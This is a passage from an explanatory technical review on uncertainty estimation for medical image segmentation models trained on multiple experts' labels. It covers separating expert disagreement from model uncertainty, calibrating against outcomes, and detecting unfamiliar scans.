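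Simulations can hide the problem too. Jungo and colleagues trained networks on the labels of all five simulated observers, and on the sharp images the networks overlapped almost perfectly with the true outline (a Dice score of 0.99). But the simulated observers moved points at random around the true outline, so their errors cancelled. The test doesn't show how the networks would perform if the observers all erred in the same direction.

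There is some evidence that disagreement and error go together. Raghu and colleagues' models predicted disagreement about retinal photographs, and they were also fairly good at finding images where the usual grade differed from a consensus of specialists. That supports using disagreement to choose cases for review. But the result doesn't show how often doctors are wrong when they all agree, and the specialists' consensus was still an opinion. Only later diagnoses can show how often doctors miss a disease that the photograph doesn't reveal.

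The best remedy is to calibrate against outcomes where they exist. A single biopsy result per patient can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but results from many patients can be used to check the average probability. A developer can collect the lesions that all four radiologists judged harmless and count how many were cancer. If 9 out of 300 were, a model that gives such lesions a 0.1% probability of cancer underestimates the rate by a factor of 30. If none were, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

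Those outcomes are hard to collect because doctors rarely biopsy a lesion that everyone considers harmless. The developer would usually need follow-up scans or health records instead. A model that estimates the chance of cancer needs these outcomes, but one that only draws outlines may not, because its task is to predict where a radiologist would draw the edge.

### Unfamiliar images

A model trained on graders' labels learns how much experts disagree about images like those in the training data. Training doesn't determine its output for a scan from a new type of machine, or for one that shows a disease missing from the data. The network may well give every pixel a probability of 0.99 or 0.01. The predicted disagreement $q(1-q)$ would then be about 0.01, the same as for a scan that experts would all label the same way.

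The theoretical guarantees don't cover inputs unlike the training data. Ciosek and colleagues assume that all examples come from the same source. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model calibrated on pairs predicts 50% with a variance of 0.0025, the true share of experts lies within 22 points of 50% for at least 95% of such inputs. But this guarantee applies only to random inputs from the source of the training data. Ahdritz and colleagues list detecting unfamiliar inputs as an open question.

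Training a model on pairs of answers can make its uncertainty reliable on familiar text but not on text unlike its training data. In one experiment, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model this way on questions about the digits of π. Their confidence score divides the probability of an answer by its probability after the model has seen that answer once, so in a calibrated model it can't exceed 1. In rare cases the score was about 10,000 or more, usually because the answer was malformed and unlike anything in the training data.

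Evidence that a model's uncertainty follows expert disagreement doesn't settle whether that disagreement is the right target either. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* groups test pixels by how much the graders agreed. The model's entropy was near zero where they agreed, moderate where they partly agreed and highest where they disagreed. That is a good result for familiar images, but it doesn't test the model on unfamiliar ones.

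Jungo and colleagues trained networks to outline the cavity left by brain-tumour surgery in MRI scans of 30 patients, using either all three experts' labels or a single merged label. Keeping all the labels made the uncertainty match the experts' disagreement better, but only in the half of the patients whose cavities the network outlined well. With 15 patients in each half, this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that learned disagreement is useful only on images where the model performs well.

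Bai and Bai tested unfamiliar inputs more directly, by blurring scans, pasting a patch into them and using images with a liver tumour. They mapped the variance among 10 sampled masks. The maps highlighted the organ edges in the blurred scan, and the patch and the tumour in the others. They published only example pictures and no detection rate. They also divided the variances by the largest one. If they did this separately for each image, the brightest spot in every map looks equally bright, however small its variance. The maps may show where in an image the model is least sure, but not whether it is less sure than on a normal scan.

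#### Why developers add a separate estimate

In their 2024 paper on prostate and lung scans, Zepf and colleagues recommend first using a measure of model uncertainty to test whether an image resembles the training data, and relying on the predicted disagreement only if it does. For this test, they suggest dropout, several separately trained networks, or the distance between the new image's internal features and those of the training images.

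The estimates of data uncertainty and model uncertainty have to stay separate because either can make up nearly all of the same total variance, and the right response depends on which one it is. A second radiologist would be useful if the experts disagree, but if the scan is unfamiliar to the model, the right response is to ignore the model.

Jungo and colleagues combined training on all the experts' labels with dropout, which they noted doesn't restrict the labels a network can train on. But they measured uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged prediction, which combines expert disagreement with model uncertainty. Inoshita and Ueno separated the two in their work on emotions in Reddit comments. Their version with 30 sampled sets of weights came closer to the annotators' distribution than five separately trained networks did (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.490 against 0.528), so estimating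 model uncertainty need not make predictions of disagreement less accurate.

A separate estimate can still be wrong, because networks that share a blind spot, like the eight that Johnson and colleagues compared, can also agree on an unfamiliar image. *JUCAL* (2026) tries to improve such estimates after training by adjusting an ensemble's data uncertainty and model uncertainty together, using two adjustable numbers where temperature scaling uses one. This can correct the balance between the two uncertainties on images similar to those used to fit the adjustment, but it can't reveal a blind spot that all the networks share.

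Developers should test these estimates on familiar and unfamiliar scans together before relying on them. Zepf and colleagues call for datasets that contain several masks per image as well as realistic, labelled examples of unfamiliar scans. Evaluators could then credit a model for reproducing the experts' disagreement on familiar scans only if it also flagged the unfamiliar ones.
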